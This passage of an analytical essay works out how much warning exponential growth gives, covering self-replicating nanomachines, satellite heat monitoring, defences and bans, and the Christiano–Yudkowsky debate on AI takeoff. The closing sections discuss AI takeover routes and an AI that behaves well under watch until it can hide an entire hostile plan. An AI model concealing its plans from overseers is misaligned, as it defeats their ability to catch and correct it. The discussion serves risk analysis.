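A detector a thousand times more sensitive adds only ten doublings to the warning of runaway growth, for the same reason that a much lower size limit brings the end of growth only slightly closer. If something doubles in a time T, and people notice it at size D and have to stop it before it reaches size H, the time they have is

W = T × log₂(H/D).

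The table gives the warning time for three doubling times. Binder expects an automated economy to double in a year, two weeks is close to his figure for a lightweight solar fleet, and 100 seconds is the doubling time of an ecophagic machine.

| Size when noticed, as a share of the final size | Doublings left | One doubling a year | One every two weeks | One every 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
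| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 3 months | 11 minutes |
| One millionth | 20 | 20 years | 9 months | 33 minutes |
| One billionth | 30 | 30 years | 14 months | 50 minutes |

These times are guaranteed minimums only if nothing can double faster. Binder's one-year doubling time is an estimate of what an economy would do, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum. Growth may also speed up, as Forethought expects it to for robots. If the doubling time starts at a year and halves after every three doublings, the 6.6 years shrink to 4.7. If it halves after every doubling, the total is just under two years.

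A heat limit has the opposite effect. Suppose machines double every 100 seconds, and people notice them when they weigh a billionth of their final mass. Waste heat would begin to slow their growth about 26 minutes later (at 100 MJ per kilogram and 300 K). They would then need about seven months to finish by Freitas's estimate, or about 27 days if we count only the heat from what they build.

### The case for early detection

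Freitas concluded that every ecophagy scenario he examined appeared to allow early detection, if someone kept a close watch. Machines that multiply fast give off a lot of heat, which satellites could detect. Those slow enough to stay cool would need years, during which people could find them by sampling soil, water and air.

In one of his scenarios, replicators grow on carbon in the deep sea before reaching land. He assumed that oceanographers would notice if the water at the bottom became 1°C warmer than the water 100 metres above it. Still water conducts heat so poorly that 0.005 watts per square metre would maintain this difference. Over the whole seabed, that is about 2×10¹² watts, a tenth of present human energy use. Machines with a copying time of 1,000 seconds would give off that much heat once their total mass reached about 20 million kg, less than a billionth of the mass of carbon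 available to them.

At 1,000 seconds per doubling, reaching the limit from a billionth of it would take about 30 doublings, or a little over eight hours, if fuel didn't run short first.

The temperature signal would also arrive far too late. The difference Freitas describes requires the bottom 100 metres of water to warm by half a degree on average. That takes 2.1×10⁸ joules per square metre, or about 1,300 years of heating at his threshold of 0.005 watts per square metre. Machines that doubled every 1,000 seconds would supply the heat much sooner, but by then their mass would exceed 7×10¹⁴ kg, over half of what he expects them to reach by consuming the entire biosphere. Thermometers at the bottom or near a dense patch would detect the warming earlier. But by his figure, the heat flowing up from the Earth's interior is ten times as strong as his threshold, and currents carry it away without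 the bottom water becoming 10°C warmer.

Sampling would work much better. When the machines totalled 20 million kg, there would be about 20 million of them on each square metre of seabed. In the lowest millimetre of water they would be roughly as common as natural cells of their size or larger, so anyone who examined a sample closely could find them. The warning time would then depend on how often someone took a sample.

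Freitas's figures for airborne replicators that block sunlight leave less time to respond than the conclusion suggests. He expects instruments to detect the machines at 1% of full opacity, three and a half hours before they reach it. Better dust monitors might detect them at a hundred-millionth of the mass needed for full opacity, but this millionfold improvement would only quadruple the warning, to about 14 hours. He proposes cleaning the atmosphere with a fleet of machines that drag fine nets through it, and a single sweep would take 24 hours. He argues that the defenders could still catch up, because growth stops being exponential once the replicators shade one another, and that denser filters might process all the air in 15 minutes.

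### What satellites can measure

In 2000, Freitas took 4°C of warming, or 20 watts of waste heat per square metre in his model, as roughly the threshold for immediate detection. NASA's CERES instruments, which measure the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the infrared it emits, can now detect much smaller changes. *State of CERES* (Loeb, 2026) puts the Earth's net gain of energy at 0.53 watts per square metre for the ten years to February 2010 and 1.25 for the ten years to February 2026. The increase of 0.72 watts per square metre is 28 times smaller than Freitas's threshold, but across the Earth's surface it still amounts to about 370 TW, or 18 times human energy use.

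The instruments achieve this partly by averaging over years of weather. Even with two decades of data, Loeb estimates a trend of 0.45 watts per square metre per decade with an uncertainty of 0.2. Something that doubles every two weeks would double 260 times in ten years.

Measuring the planet's energy balance would also be a poor way to get early warning of slower growth. If an economy's waste heat started at 20 TW and doubled every year, it would take a little over four years to match the 0.72-watt change, and people would have seen the factories long before then. Two and a half years later, the waste heat would reach 4 watts per square metre, the same as the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

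Infrared images that show hot spots are better for detecting fast growth. The newest weather satellites scan most of a hemisphere every ten minutes, which is often enough to track anything that takes hours to double. Machines that doubled every 100 seconds would multiply 64-fold between one image and the next, and clouds could hide them for longer.

The measurements also have to continue. Stockholm University's *Earth's Energy Imbalance More Than Doubled in Recent Decades* (2025) reports that the CERES instruments will soon go out of service and that only one replacement, Libera, is under construction, with a launch planned for 2027. The climate scientist Thorsten Mauritsen warns that by the early 2030s the record could depend on that one instrument.

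People may also measure a signal without understanding it. Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is rising much faster than scientists expected* puts the 2023 imbalance at 1.8 watts per square metre, twice what models had estimated. The unexpected half comes to about 460 TW, more than 20 times human energy use. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Why is Earth's Energy Imbalance Growing?*, scientists had measured the imbalance reliably for 25 years, but its growth still surprised them. In March 2026, 44 researchers met to work out the cause.

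That puzzle is not a sign of ecophagy. By Loeb's figures, the main change is that the Earth absorbs 1.39 watts per square metre more sunlight than it did in the 2000s, whereas waste heat would raise infrared emission without any extra sunlight. But specialists can spend years trying to explain a signal of this size, so a warning of hours or weeks is of little use unless someone has decided in advance what would count as an alarm.

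### Whether a response would come in time

Freitas gives a simple condition for holding an infestation steady with defending machines that don't copy themselves. Their total mass must be at least

(t/τ) × M,

where M is the mass of the replicators, τ their copying time and t the time a defender needs to find and disable one of them. If t is 10 seconds and τ is 100, the defenders need a tenth of the replicators' mass. He expects t to be much shorter than τ, since breaking a complicated machine is easier than building one. Defenders also don't have to hide or reproduce, and governments could stockpile them.

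A stockpile of defenders stays the same size while the replicators keep doubling. If the replicators double every 100 seconds, a response that starts about 17 minutes late, after ten more doublings, needs about a thousand times as many defenders.

Freitas also calculates what it would take to inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. It would take 10²¹ microscopic monitors, which together would fill 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts. They would find a milligram of hostile machines in a large redwood within about a tenth of a second. The arithmetic is correct, but the monitors would themselves be very advanced nanotechnology, and someone might build the first free-living replicator years before anyone could build that many monitors.

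Not all of his policy recommendations depend on having one. He called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves, with exemptions for computer simulations and for biological work, which had its own rules. He also wanted constant infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface from geostationary satellites, and a long research programme on countermeasures that would eventually include sampling on land, at sea and in the air. The moratorium looks like the most valuable of these, because it is the only one that doesn't depend on people acting fast enough after the replicators have started.

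Governments gave the subject little attention. Freitas and Merkle recount that in 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release into nature. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could work for manufacturing.

### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

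An accident would require a machine that can survive and copy itself outdoors, and designers can avoid making one. Under guidelines that Freitas and Merkle helped draft for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in an uncontrolled natural environment. A designer could make them depend on a "vitamin" that doesn't occur in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines might be a little too cautious, but noted that people could relax them later, as biologists had done with the rules for recombinant DNA.

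Chris Phoenix and Drexler went further in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), arguing that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-copying machines at all. Drexler (2004) summarises the paper in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, saying that systems that do not replicate themselves do the job more simply and efficiently. Phoenix and Drexler had in mind a factory whose molecular machines stay fixed in place and work on supplied chemicals under outside control. Such a factory could make the parts for a second one, much as a workshop full of lathes can make more lathes, so output could still grow exponentially. But its machines could not live in a forest, because they would have no supplied chemicals or outside control there.

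If they are right, the chance of an accident depends on whether anyone builds a machine that can feed itself from nature, which would be harder to design than a factory and less useful. Growth limits affect whether such a machine would need three hours or three years to eat the biosphere, but not the chance of an accident. Drexler complained that talk of grey goo had distracted people from more serious questions, including strategic competition.

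The argument is convincing about what a sensible manufacturer would do. It can't rule out that someone would build a free-living replicator on purpose, which is why Phoenix and Drexler wanted a ban. It also doesn't cover organisms, which already feed themselves from nature.

### Damage at a small fraction of the maximum

In the formula for warning time, H is the size that people must keep the growth from reaching. It can be far smaller than the largest size that physics allows. Biologists estimated in 2021 that all the Covid-19 virus particles in the world at any one time weighed between 0.1 and 10 kg, yet the virus killed millions of people. A limit based on how much of the world's living matter could become virus would have been enormous, and it would not have helped anyone predict those deaths.

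If people notice the growth at a millionth of its final size, and damage becomes irreversible at a ten-thousandth, they have 6.6 doublings to act, not the 20 it takes to reach full size. If the damage comes before the growth is large enough to notice, they have no warning.

Freitas recognised this problem and described attacks in which replicators multiply quietly, stop at some critical number and only then begin to destroy. Once they stop copying, their doubling time and heat per kilogram no longer matter, and preparation is the defenders' only remaining advantage. He therefore urged authorities to find such machines while they were still multiplying. This concern is in tension with his abstract, which presents the 20 months needed to convert the biosphere as reassuring. That figure is a limit on growth, and an attacker who only wants to destroy doesn't need to convert the whole biosphere.

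The danger from industrial growth may lie in one side's size relative to another's. Forethought warns that a country leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage. If two rivals grow along the same path but one starts three months earlier, the leader has 19% more industry when industry doubles once a year, and 90 times as much when it doubles every two weeks. Both rivals could still be far below any ceiling set by heat or materials.

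Other harms don't require growth in physical production. Existing nuclear arsenals could kill hundreds of millions of people. Forethought points out that many routes to an AI takeover involve controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could bring a takeover sooner. But an AI might instead use computers, weapons and institutions that already exist, in which case limits on building factories wouldn't slow it down.

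### Would the economy give a warning first?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to transform the economy visibly before it becomes powerful enough to take over. His test for a "slow takeoff", quoted by the research group AI Impacts, is that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years would mean growth of about 19% a year, which people would notice.

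Christiano mainly argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is almost as useful. Companies will already be using it throughout the economy by the time its successor arrives. "Slow" here means gradual, not late. Christiano expects AI to change the world sooner, because weaker systems will already have large effects.

Yudkowsky disagreed in a 2021 exchange with Christiano, saying he mainly expected world growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson thought AI would arrive gradually over decades, as the Industrial Revolution had.

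One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that the economy absorbs new technology slowly. If an AI designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients hardly benefit, because most of the delay is in testing and approval. Weaker AIs would then not show up in growth figures, however impressive they were in the laboratory, and a later AI that took over would not wait for approval.

He also thinks that a small gain in ability can produce a sudden change in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of a hostile plan would have good reason to behave well, since its operators would catch it if it tried the plan, but one that could hide the whole plan might act. Its ability could rise smoothly between those two levels while everyone watching saw only good behaviour before a disaster.

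Yudkowsky and Christiano also draw different lessons from evolution. Human brains resemble those of chimpanzees, yet only humans have built nuclear power stations, so Yudkowsky concludes that a modest change in design can have an enormous effect. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building things, whereas AI companies work directly on making their systems useful. When many companies spend heavily on the same goal, he argues, they leave few large gains for a newcomer to find all at once. He adds that if some AI could improve itself beyond recognition in a day, an earlier one could probably have done it in a month.

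Yudkowsky answers with the example of a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but at 1.001 the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations. The example is correct, but how sudden the growth is depends on how long each generation takes. At 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations, which is a fraction of a second for the neutrons in a reactor but would be 173 years for an AI that took three months to produce each successor. Crossing a threshold produces a sudden jump only if each generation is very short or brings a large gain.

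There is some historical evidence for both. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Its candidates are all in prehistory, most likely between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, where the figures are little better than guesses. That favours Christiano, though he still put the chance of such a jump with AI at about 30%. But European powers had taken control of much of the Americas by 1700, well before world growth picked up in the 19th century, so a rise in world output would have come too late to warn the people they conquered.

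Measures closer to the AI could give earlier warning than GDP. METR found from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which nobody could have learned from GDP figures. But such measures track ability, and Yudkowsky's point about concealment is that knowing an AI's abilities isn't enough to predict how it will use them.

Physical limits on industry do not settle the disagreement, and in one respect they help Yudkowsky's side. Construction times and the shortage of chip plants make it hard for the world economy to double in a year without warning. They also mean the economy could take years to show the effects of an AI that already exists. If that AI can do irreversible harm with machines people have already built, these limits would delay the economic growth that Christiano expects to serve as the warning, but not the harm itself.
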